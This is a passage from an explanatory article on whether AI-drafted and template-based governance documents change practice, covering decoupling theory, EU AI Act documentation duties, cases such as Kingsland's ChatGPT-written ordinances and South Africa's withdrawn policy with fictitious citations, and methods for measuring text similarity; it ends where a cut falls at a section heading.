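# AI-drafted and template-based AI governance: whether written rules change practice

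## Governance documents and the gap between rule and practice

An AI governance document is any written rule, policy, assessment or report that sets out how an organisation or government will control its use or development of artificial intelligence. These documents vary widely in authority. A staff AI-use policy might be a single page that forbids employees from pasting client records into a public chatbot. Google's 2018 AI Principles are a short list of aims, the first of which is to be socially beneficial. Canadian federal departments complete an impact assessment before they use an automated decision system, answering a questionnaire that scores how much harm the system could do. Developers of the most capable models write safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and who in the company is responsible for them. In 2019, San Francisco passed an ordinance that barred its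 own departments from using facial recognition.

Many organisations no longer write governance documents from scratch. Some start from a template, a pre-written document that many organisations adopt with small changes. Others ask an AI system for a draft. A template gives every adopter the same wording, while an AI system can produce new wording on each request, though possibly with much the same content. Critics suspect that both methods produce respectable, interchangeable documents that don't change how people work.

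The suspicion that written rules may not change practice is much older than AI. Sociologists have argued about it since the 1970s, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### What organisations have to write down

Some of the demand for documents comes from standards and law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. NIST asks organisations to have policies for managing AI risk, and to document who holds which role, what each system is for, which risks they found and how they tested for them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, puts more pressure on organisations to comply because outside auditors can certify them against it. Certification requires a written AI policy, stated objectives, risk and impact assessments, a risk treatment plan and records of internal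 audits.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it requires the most paperwork from providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Under the current text, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date, and supply instructions for use. It must also run a quality management system, with "written policies, procedures and instructions" on thirteen topics, from data handling to the responsibilities of management and staff. Authorities can ask for these papers for ten years after the system reaches the market. The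 law will also create a template, because the Commission must design a simplified technical documentation form that smaller companies may use and that the bodies that assess conformity must accept.

Few of these duties concern documentation alone. Article 9, for instance, requires a provider's risk management system to be "established, implemented, documented and maintained". Of these four requirements, an outsider can quickly check only the documentation.

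Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, by the dates in law firm A&O Shearman's client briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety legislation. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management systems, only in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

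Once the EU has published one of those harmonised standards in its Official Journal, a company that conforms to it is presumed to meet the matching legal duties. Until the other standards arrive, companies have to prepare for 2027 and 2028 largely without an official model, which makes borrowing someone else's text look attractive.

### Why organisations keep rules they do not follow

By the 1970s researchers had collected plenty of evidence that formal rules control work poorly. People in organisations often broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented, and kept inspection too vague to coordinate anything. If organisations write rules to steer the work, as is usually assumed, why do they keep producing more of them?

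Most later work builds on the answer Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They use "formal structure" to mean the blueprint of an organisation: its offices, departments, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that tie them together. They argue that organisations adopt much of this structure because the society around them regards it as the proper way to do things. They call such shared beliefs "myths", meaning prescriptions, not necessarily false, that people take for granted whatever their effect on results.

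Adopting the prescribed structure earns an organisation legitimacy by giving it an acceptable way to explain its conduct. A company with an AI policy and a review board can point to them when a customer or a court asks whether it took care. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a No Smoking sign, which a building's owners need to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. They also cite econometric forecasts. Even if nobody reads, understands or believes a forecast, it reassures investors and lets managers show that they followed a prudent procedure if the plan fails. Legitimacy brings loans, donations, customers and staff commitment, so the structure helps the organisation survive even if it does not improve the work.

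Meyer and Rowan also wrote that once a society has standard professions, programmes and procedures, the building blocks of organisation lie "littered around the societal landscape" and take little energy to assemble. They made this point in 1977, long before AI could draft governance documents.

Problems arise when people try to apply the adopted rules in their work. Some rules slow the work without helping to get it done. Others are too general for the case at hand. For example, a policy that requires a bias review before any model goes live applies equally to a tool for booking meeting rooms and one that ranks job applicants. Because the rules come from different sources, they can also contradict one another, as when a privacy officer wants data deleted and an auditor wants it kept.

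An organisation in this position has several ways out, and Meyer and Rowan found a price on each. It can refuse the outside demands and lose the support that came with them. It can follow the rules rigidly and shut out the world, until insiders and outsiders notice that it no longer copes. It can admit openly that its structure does not fit its work, which destroys the legitimacy it was after. Or it can promise reform, and thereby concede that the present arrangement is defective. (Anyone who has read a few corporate statements on responsible AI will recognise the last of these.)

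Organisations tend to allow a lasting gap between what their formal policy prescribes and what their people do, which is called decoupling. Managers delegate the awkward parts to professionals and avoid checking them closely. Goals become vague, or shift from results to activities, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Data on results are no longer visible. Staff settle conflicts informally, often against the written rules, and come to value the ability to get along with colleagues. Ceremonial compliance occurs when an organisation adopts the visible signs of compliance to gain acceptance, without the conduct they stand for.

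Inspection threatens this arrangement because an inspector might find the gap between rule and practice. It also insults the people inspected by questioning whether they act competently and in good faith, which the arrangement assumes they do. So organisations keep inspection rare or make it ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies to cooperate by accepting credentials and categories at face value, partly because doing so is steadier and more predictable than real control. For AI governance, this implies that adding another layer of checkers may not help if they have the same reasons to avoid looking closely.

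Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence that ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent", since people who commit themselves to the façade often also commit themselves to making things work behind it. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse overall. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons, some intentionally and some without planning to.

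Meyer and Rowan's theory has two limits that matter for AI. First, they illustrated their propositions, mostly with schools, hospitals and public agencies, but left the testing to others. Their paper therefore gives a reason to look for decoupling but doesn't show that a given AI policy suffers from it. Second, they expected the degree of decoupling to vary. They placed organisations on a scale, from those that survive on performance because buyers can inspect and easily judge their output, to those that depend on confidence because nobody can easily appraise it. In their example, customers and governments can examine and condemn a car, but not a high-school graduate.

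Questions about AI systems fall at different points on that scale. Anyone with test data can measure how often a system misreads an invoice. It is far harder to settle whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, or whether a new model is safe enough to release. The theory predicts the widest gaps between rule and practice on these harder questions, which are also the ones people most want governance documents to address.

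A policy that existed only on paper can later come to govern an organisation's practice, a process called recoupling. So if a policy is ceremonial today, that is weak evidence about whether it will still be ceremonial in five years.

### Why the rules come out alike

Meyer and Rowan explained why organisations take their rules from outside. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) examined what happens when a whole field does so. They used the term institutional isomorphism for the tendency of organisations under the same pressures to adopt similar structures and rules, whether or not these suit their work. They considered it a paradox that organisations become more alike as each changes itself for sensible reasons. They attributed the effect to the state and the professions more than to market competition, and distinguished three kinds of pressure.

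Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organisation, above all governments. The AI Act, for example, will require every provider of a high-risk system to have a written quality management system covering the same thirteen topics, so their tables of contents will very likely match.

Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that does not know what works copies one that seems to know. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when nobody could point to a proven way of writing one. The sequence is consistent with imitation but does not establish it, because governments had begun to ask for such documents in the same months, which is a mild form of coercion.

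Normative pressure comes from the professions. Lawyers, auditors and risk managers train in similar places and take their idea of good practice with them when they change employers. An example is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide to the code. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and those who do must describe in their safety frameworks who holds each of four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The guide relates these requirements to best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. A developer who works through the checklist will produce an organisation chart that a risk manager from one of those industries would find familiar. The chart might also suit a company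 that trains AI models, since safety-critical industries presumably learned some of their habits from past failures.

Real documents usually exert more than one kind of pressure. The guide, for example, contains professional norms and comes from a body with legal power.

DiMaggio and Powell also hypothesized about which conditions affect this process, including unclear goals and uncertain technology. AI governance has plenty of both, so the theory gives good reason to expect uniform documents, though it does not guarantee them. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objected that three decades of research in this tradition had focused on convergence and overlooked how often institutions diverge. Anyone looking for similar AI policies will find some, so a comparison is more informative if it also includes policies that differ.

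### A policy can fail while everyone obeys it

Organisations can also follow a policy that does not achieve its purpose, a failure known as means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this failure had become more common and more consequential. Organisations now face heavy pressure to be transparent and accountable, so they align their practices with their policies, but they often cannot show that the practices achieve anything.

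A benefits agency might require a human to review every refusal an AI system recommends. Caseworkers might break this rule by skipping the review because they have two hundred files a day. They might also open every file, read the recommendation, find nothing on the screen that would let them disagree, and click "confirm". They would then be following the rule without helping any applicant. EU legislators evidently had this risk in mind. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

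Enforcement might fix the first failure, but in the second it only produces more compliance activity. Bromley and Powell expected three consequences when organisations monitor activities whose link to results is unclear: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources are diverted from core goals. A company that responds to each AI incident with a new committee, a revised policy and another form could show all three while complying fully with its rules.

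The wording of a rule can also make this second gap easier or harder to see. Before the 2026 amendment, Article 4 of the AI Act obliged companies to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that duty with one to take measures that support the development of literacy, on the grounds that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and weighed hardest on small ones. Because the new duty requires an activity rather than a result, a company can comply by running a course, whatever its staff learn from it. Staff may learn just as much as before, but the duty no longer gives anyone a reason to check.

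Making a rule easier to enforce can make it less effective. A manager who wants to be certain that staff follow a rule will make it concrete, uniform and easy to check, for instance "complete all forty fields before deployment". Such a rule leaves little room for the judgment that unusual cases need. A looser rule, such as "consider who could be harmed", might do more good when careful people apply it, but nobody could be certain whether staff had followed it.

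### Four claims inside one complaint

Critics of AI-drafted and template-based governance usually complain that machines now mass-produce boilerplate policies that nobody follows and no regulator can see through. This complaint combines at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. AI makes governance documents cheap to draft.
2. The documents become alike.
3. Organisations do not carry them out.
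4. Checkers cannot tell which organisations do and which do not.

People slide from one to the next very easily, and none of the steps is safe.

Making policies easier to draft does not necessarily make them more alike. Copying a template already took little effort, so templates alone could explain why policies are uniform. A drafter using AI could spend the time saved fitting the text to the organisation, which would produce more varied policies than the template did. Comparing the texts would show whether drafters do this in practice.

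Similarity between policies is even weaker evidence of conduct. No Smoking signs are highly standardised and people in most offices obey them, while a policy written for one company may go unread. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations in a field would share a formal structure but differ widely in practice, which means an observer can learn almost nothing about any one of them from the shared text. There are reasons to expect some connection between similarity and practice. If a twelve-person company adopts a template that includes an "AI ethics committee", the committee will probably never meet. However, new employees may already know a common text, and an inspector can compare it across companies. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and measuring the similarity of documents will not answer it.

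When an organisation ignores its policy, how hard the lapse is to detect depends on what the checker looks at. Proxy compliance means satisfying the signals that checkers can observe, such as documents and scores, instead of reducing the harm, and it works only against a checker who looks only at those signals. Auditors have stronger tools. In an attestation, an independent auditor signs a statement that an organisation's description of its controls is fair and that the controls were tested. In re-performance, the checker independently carries out the control again instead of reading the record that someone did it, so a well-drafted policy does not help the organisation pass. For the benefits agency, that could mean taking fifty confirmed refusals, giving a fresh caseworker the full files and enough time, and counting how many refusals that caseworker would reverse.

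Careful governance can be hard to detect even when every company in a field follows its AI policy. If customers and regulators see only the policies, a careful company cannot prove its care, because a careless newcomer could publish the same text. Easy drafting may directly worsen this problem, even if policies are not generic and companies do not neglect them. When a thorough, specific policy took weeks of skilled work, its existence was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the problem. If an AI system can produce an equally thorough and specific policy in a few minutes, that evidence is weaker, including for the organisations that did think. It is unclear how strong the evidence ever was, since companies could buy policies from consultants long before chatbots existed.

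None of the four claims covers means–ends decoupling. An organisation could write its AI policy by hand, use wording unlike any other organisation's, follow the policy every day and prove to an auditor that it does, yet the people the policy was meant to protect might still be no safer.

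## How AI systems come to write policies and laws

Anyone who drafts a rule by hand has to make decisions. A noise limit for a data centre, for example, needs a decibel level and a place to measure it, and the drafter has to at least notice that these are choices. An AI system can produce the whole rule without its user making any of them. People still decide to ask for the rule, and officials still vote on it, but there may be no one who can explain the choices it contains.

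Most of the evidence about AI drafting concerns ordinary laws and office policies, but a few of the documents are about AI governance. Poynter's *Is your mayor using ChatGPT?* reports that Bellingham, Washington, used ChatGPT to help write its draft AI policy, based on staff chat logs obtained by a local reporter. The drafting steps are much the same whatever the subject.

One of the first known cases of an AI-written law came from Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, in 2023. The Associated Press reported that a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for a law to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT produced the full text and its justification within seconds. Rosário submitted it unchanged, his colleagues passed it unanimously, and he did not reveal its origin until it had taken effect. Rosário chose the specific policy goal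 himself, but later users have left much more to AI.

### Three minutes in Kingsland

In the autumn of 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used to write laws. Some governments refused, citing legal privilege. Many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, who has managed Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the south-east corner of Georgia, since 2014, handed over his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) is based on that history.

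In the early months, Spell mostly used ChatGPT to revise emails. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), drawing on Hsieh's investigation, reports that by spring 2025 he was using it several times on most working days, and that ChatGPT was drafting rules on zoning variances, staff benefits and the powers of the city manager himself.

Late that year Spell began to hear talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no standards for one. He found regulations that DeKalb County, an urban county that includes part of Atlanta, was considering. On 23 December he gave them to ChatGPT with the prompt "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. He accepted its suggestions for additions within minutes and, according to Guillaud, wrote none of the wording himself. Before the city council voted on the ordinance,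 one member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together." The council passed it 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent.

The law was substantial on paper, and News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists its main provisions: a special permit for major data centres, a distance of 500 feet from residential zones (300 in some cases), day and night noise limits, and closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. It also had faults that a reader without local knowledge would miss. The ordinance confined data centres of more than 100,000 square feet to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). Another clause let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. The city had also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires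 before zoning decisions, although Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one.

Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the conservation group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while drafting an email to her, he told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". The following month, he apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the council later rescinded it. The businessman had already withdrawn his request.

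ChatGPT is not clearly to blame for all of this. Someone adapting DeKalb's rules by hand could also have included a zone that Kingsland lacks, and the city would have had to consider a hearing whoever wrote the text. But a clerk who spends a week on an ordinance will probably open the zoning code and may ask a planner or a lawyer a question, and either of them might have brought up the hearing. People have little reason to ask when the draft is finished in a minute.

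Other documents passed with even less editing. Spell asked ChatGPT for a policy under Title VI, the US law against discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the city passed the result four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). ChatGPT wrote a policy on pregnant workers in about fifteen seconds.

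The clearest record of drafting without human judgment is an October 2025 session on backflow, the reverse flow that can carry contaminated water into the public supply. Since April, ChatGPT had ended more than half of its replies to Spell by offering to do another task. After a first draft on backflow, it offered a fully formatted ordinance with recitals, definitions and a transition plan. Spell replied "yes" forty seconds later. It then offered a resolution setting fees and inspection schedules, and then a guide for staff and water customers. He said yes to both. The session lasted about three minutes, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

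The law included an annual registration fee of $25. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that this should have been a one-time charge, and did not recognise another of the fees. A yearly charge on residents seems to have become law without anyone in Kingsland choosing it.

Spell did not accept every offer, and some of his prompts stated real aims. In March 2025 he asked for an ordinance on tiny houses that would protect existing neighbourhoods, give the new district its own planning rules and keep it attractive. He left the details to ChatGPT. A planning official from another county who read the result for Hsieh found many provisions vague. One set a minimum distance of about 150 metres without making clear whether to measure it from the nearest house or from the property line. That difference could decide whether anyone can build on a given plot. When Hsieh asked what certain terms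 in another resolution meant, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from.

Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance, that AI is not running the city, and that the city uses a draft as written if it meets the city's needs without editing. His argument has some merit, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to change in a good draft, so unchanged wording does not prove neglect. The errors are better evidence of neglect. Comparing the draft with the zoning map would have revealed the missing district, and showing the fee schedule to the water superintendent would have exposed the mistake in it. Both passages made sense, so a reviewer who read only for sense would have missed both errors.

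Mila Gascó-Hernández, a University at Albany researcher who studies local governments' use of AI, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without "reading it, reviewing it, adapting it to their local context". Of these three failures, the failure to adapt the output to local context is the best documented in Kingsland.

Without ChatGPT, Kingsland might have adopted DeKalb's rules with the names changed, or had no rules when the rezoning request arrived. It probably wouldn't have had a lawyer's careful draft, since Spell often does work that an in-house lawyer or grant writer would do in a richer city. He was using a free account, which restricted his access to the strongest models. A stronger model might have prompted him to check whether the city had a heavy industrial zone, but somebody would almost certainly have had to tell it what the water superintendent wanted to charge.

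Kingsland also shows how this can happen but not how often it does. It was the only one of more than 120 governments to supply a full record, and it is hard to guess which way that biases the picture. Governments that used ChatGPT more may have refused, or a manager who saw nothing wrong with the practice may have both used it more and disclosed more readily.

### Invented references in South Africa's AI policy

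Kingsland had no staff to spare for checking. A national government has many more staff, but South Africa still published a draft AI policy that cited nonexistent sources.

The Cabinet approved the draft for public comment in meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026. The government published it in the Government Gazette dated 10 April and gave the public two months to respond. Solly Malatsi, the minister of communications and digital technologies, withdrew it on 26 April after revelations about the reference list.

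Malatsi confirmed less than many retellings suggest. In his statement in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said his department's internal inquiry had found "various fictitious sources" in the list. He inferred that the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. This is a good inference because language models are known for producing convincing references to works that don't exist, and human drafters seldom have a reason to. But it applies only to the citations, and his statement leaves open whether AI wrote any of the policy itself, or how much.

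He promised "consequence management" for the people responsible for drafting and for quality assurance, so there was a checking stage between the drafters and the Cabinet. Ministers do not normally look up footnotes. They assume that the department has done so, much as Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to take credentials at face value. Malatsi said in September that his side had given "very, very robust" feedback on the policy since the first draft. If so, nobody checked the references during several rounds of comment on the substance, although a junior employee with library access could have done it in an afternoon.

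The withdrawal has delayed the policy considerably. The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Schutters' *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) reports that Malatsi now aims to put a new draft before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027, eleven months after the withdrawal. A final policy would come later still if the Cabinet again invites public comment.

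### Bills that reach professional drafters

The US House of Representatives employs lawyers to find such errors before they become law. Its Office of the Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into bill text and revises drafts from elsewhere. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office, and reported in August 2026 that congressional staff and outside groups were sending it bills written with Claude and ChatGPT. One person who has advised the office on technology said it spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to write the bills from scratch.

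The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes errors in these bills. Wade Ballou, who led that office until 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. One bill defines "state" as the fifty states, which can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Other drafts cite the wrong sections of existing law.

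Better models, or software that looks up every reference, can remove wrong citations. The choice between a tax credit and a deduction is harder to automate because the prompt may not contain the answer. If a member of Congress requests "tax relief for carers", a lawyer would normally ask the member's staff whether it should reach carers who owe no tax. A chatbot may ask too, but if it chooses a deduction without asking, the staff receive a finished bill that leaves out the poorest carers, and they may never realise they had a choice.

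How much extra work AI has caused is less certain than the complaints suggest. Requests to the office rose 5.7% in the first 13 months of this Congress compared with the same period of the last one, from 21,979 to 23,239. Politico cited a 72% rise, from 3,271 to 5,623, but that covered only the first 60 days. The actual complaint is that each request takes longer, which a count of requests can't measure, and the evidence for it is testimony. Warren Burke, the current legislative counsel, told Congress in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text written outside the office, by a human or a computer, often takes much longer to review and revise.

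The office prepared 30,494 bills in the last Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many lawyers since the 116th Congress (2019–2021), but their average experience has fallen by 22%. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the surge in AI text as coming after decades of decline in Congress's own institutions.

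Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber, but smaller uses are routine. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. At least on bills that go through the office, a lawyer does the part of the job that nobody did in Kingsland, and spends the time that the sender saved.

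Federal agencies may soon put the same strain on their own reviewers. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that he wanted rules that were "good enough" and that drafting one should take no more than twenty minutes. He said the department aimed to have rules ready for White House review within thirty days.

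Federal rules have to pass more checks than a city ordinance. An agency must usually publish a proposal and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. Those safeguards are designed for an agency that has its own reasons to defend. If staff generate a rule with AI in twenty minutes and work out the reasons when the comments arrive, the agency can still follow the procedure, but the public no longer learns much from it about how the agency reached its decision.

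### How much official text AI writes

Cases like these become public because somebody released records or made a visible mistake. Careful use goes unnoticed, so the number of scandals is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

More than 40% of US public-sector workers used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Gallup figures cited by Transformer. That share includes people who only used a chatbot for minor tasks, such as shortening an email, and doesn't measure how many used AI to draft rules.

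The best-known attempt to measure the text itself is *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They did not try to classify individual documents. They started from two reference sets, one of text that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and one of comparable text that they generated with a language model. Some words are more common in the second set. If P is the pattern of word use in human text and Q the pattern in AI text, a large mixed collection should look like

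(1 − α)P + αQ

where α is the share of AI text. The researchers looked for the value of α that best fits the words in the collection. Take a word that appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it turns up in 2% of the sentences in a new collection, α is about a quarter. One word would give a very rough answer, but a whole vocabulary across thousands of documents narrows it down.

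Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024, language models had written or substantially altered up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. They estimated about 18% for consumers' complaints about financial companies and just under 10% for small firms' job advertisements.

The method misses AI text that people have edited heavily, and text from models that write more like people, so the true share may be higher than these estimates. People who read a lot of AI prose may also pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimates too high. The measured share stopped growing quickly during 2024, but Liang and colleagues could not say whether use had levelled off or the newer models had become harder to recognise. Their data end in September 2024, more than two years ago, and the models have changed a great deal since.

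A more basic problem is that none of the four figures measures AI use in governance documents. Press releases come from communications offices, where speed matters and the legal stakes are usually low. Lawyers who draft regulations may use AI much less, or may use it just as much but edit more. The UN figure is the closest of the four to official rule-making, but it covers announcements. It makes substantial AI drafting of policies plausible but does not measure it.

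The method also cannot identify the author of any one document, which is usually what the public wants to know. Companies sell detectors that they say can do this, and local politicians have already argued over the results. In September 2026 Dana Barrett, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, said, based on results from the detector GPTZero, that AI had written all or part of four items on the commission's agenda, including two on the county's ethics rules. Marvin Arrington Jr., who had filed three of the items, replied that the accusation "mistakes a software-generated probability for proof", according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

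Arrington's logic was sound, whether or not AI wrote the drafts. Suppose that AI wrote 20 of 200 agenda items, and that a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the human-written ones. It would then flag 9 of the 180 human-written items, so a third of the 27 flagged items would be false positives. The false positive rate may well be higher for legal text, because its stock phrases sound impersonal even when people write them.

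AI can influence a policy without leaving detectable traces in its text. In Everett, Washington, a city employee uploaded a draft tenant protection ordinance to ChatGPT and asked what policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). A person could write every sentence of the final ordinance and still work from a list of issues that ChatGPT produced, which might be better than the list staff would have written unaided. Chat logs record this kind of use far better than any AI-text detector does, but they are available only when a government agrees to release them.

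### What AI adds to copying a neighbour

Spell's data-centre ordinance was based on text written by someone else. Cities have long copied rules, which is often sensible when they have no lawyer to spare, but careless officials have always been able to adopt rules they did not understand.

AI makes drafting much faster, but the gain on a single ordinance is modest because replacing "DeKalb County" with "Kingsland" never took very long. The bigger change is that one person can produce more. To copy a fee schedule and a staff guide as well, Spell would have had to find a city that had both and adapt each of them. With ChatGPT, he only had to agree to have them written. The council members who had to read the package still couldn't read any faster.

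The reasons given for a law have changed more. A copied ordinance includes the neighbour's preamble, which describes the neighbour's problems. If the preamble looks out of place, it alerts readers that nobody has thought about the local case. ChatGPT writes a new preamble for the city in the prompt, and in Porto Alegre it supplied the justification together with the law. A council member then sees plausible local reasons for choices that no local person made. Courts sometimes consult a preamble to work out what lawmakers intended, but lawmakers who adopted one written by ChatGPT may have had no intention on the point.

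Copied rules can contain mistakes, but their sources generally exist. South Africa's reference list included sources that do not exist, and congressional aides told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots occasionally invent bills. Invented sources are probably the easiest problem to fix, because a drafter can check each citation before publication, and AI tools that search for sources can help. It is much harder to detect when a policy gives a reason that nobody held, because there is no source to check.

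Undisclosed authorship is also partly an old problem, since cities rarely say whose ordinance they have borrowed. Few officials volunteer that they used AI either. One House staffer told Politico that it still feels taboo, and Spell did not tell his council before it voted. Clearfield, Utah, by contrast, publishes minutes with a note that staff made them with a transcription tool and ChatGPT, and that the city recorder is responsible for final approval (Florida League of Cities, 2025). Minutes are easier to check than laws, because the recorder can compare them with what people said at the meeting.

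An official puzzled by a borrowed ordinance can call the place it came from. Planners in DeKalb County could presumably explain why they proposed a particular distance from homes, and whether it suits a small coastal city. No one could explain the $25 fee in the same way, because ChatGPT wrote the backflow package. If Spell had told the council this, members might have read the package more closely and sent it to the water superintendent before the vote, but Spell still could not have told them why the charge was annual.

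## How the same wording spreads from one institution to another

Kingsland borrowed its data-centre rules from a county that was drafting them for itself, but other institutions borrow from organisations that write text for others to copy. TeachAI, which the education non-profit Code.org helped launch in 2023, publishes model guidance on AI for schools. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that grew out of San José's city government, offers a template policy for governments. The Responsible AI Institute, a Texas non-profit whose members include Amazon Web Services and Shell, offers companies a template that it calls an "industry-agnostic, plug-and-play policy document", according to Nordot's *Responsible AI Institute offers new AI policy template*.

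Hadassah Drukarch, the institute's director of policy and delivery, said that other templates, such as the GovAI Coalition's, offer only the highest-level clauses, while the institute's provides "actionable policy statements". She was promoting a product, but the difference matters to organisations that copy templates, because more specific wording needs more editing. Any organisation can copy "We use AI responsibly" unchanged, since it decides nothing. A clause such as "The risk committee approves every new tool within ten days" needs checking because it sets an approver and a deadline, and its writer doesn't know the organisation's committee.

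### Measuring likeness

To find out how much institutions copy, researchers compare their texts. One method lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document and counts the runs that appear in both. Take this twelve-word rule:

"Employees must not enter confidential client data into any public AI chatbot."

A twelve-word rule contains eight five-word sequences. Suppose another company copies the rule but changes the last word to "tool". The two versions share seven sequences and contain nine distinct ones in total, so the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. This ratio of shared items to all distinct items is called Jaccard similarity. Researchers also use it to compare lists of topics or sources.

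If the company instead replaces the sixth word, "client", with "customer", the meaning barely changes. But five of the eight sequences include that word, so only three still match and the overlap falls to 0.23. Deleting "not" lowers the score less, even though it reverses the rule.

| Change to the rule | Sequences in common | Distinct sequences in total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chatbot" becomes "tool" | 7 | 9 | 0.78 |
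| "not" disappears | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| "client" becomes "customer" | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |

By this measure, a company that permits what the original forbids has made a closer copy than one that prefers the word "customer".

The other method tries to compare meanings. A sentence-embedding model turns each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, and its developers train it so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows. For lists A and B, the cosine similarity is

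(A · B) / (|A| |B|)

where the top multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. With only two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Identical sentences score 1 and unrelated ones usually score near 0. The "client" and "customer" versions should come out close to 1.

Two sentences on the same subject can have very similar embeddings even if one permits what the other forbids, or if one sets a limit of 50 feet and the other 500. Policies on AI in schools will also score as somewhat similar whoever writes them, because they share a subject. A similarity score of 0.8 therefore means little until it is compared with the scores of policies on the same subject that were written independently.

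AI drafting makes the choice of comparison method more important. Changing every fifth word of a document removes every five-word match with the original. Few people would bother to do that by hand, but an AI system can do it in seconds, even when the user isn't trying to hide anything. Spell's prompt for the data-centre ordinance was "Rewrite this". A word-for-word comparison can still show that two institutions share text, but the absence of a match is no longer fair evidence that they drafted separately.

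### Copied text in state guidance for schools

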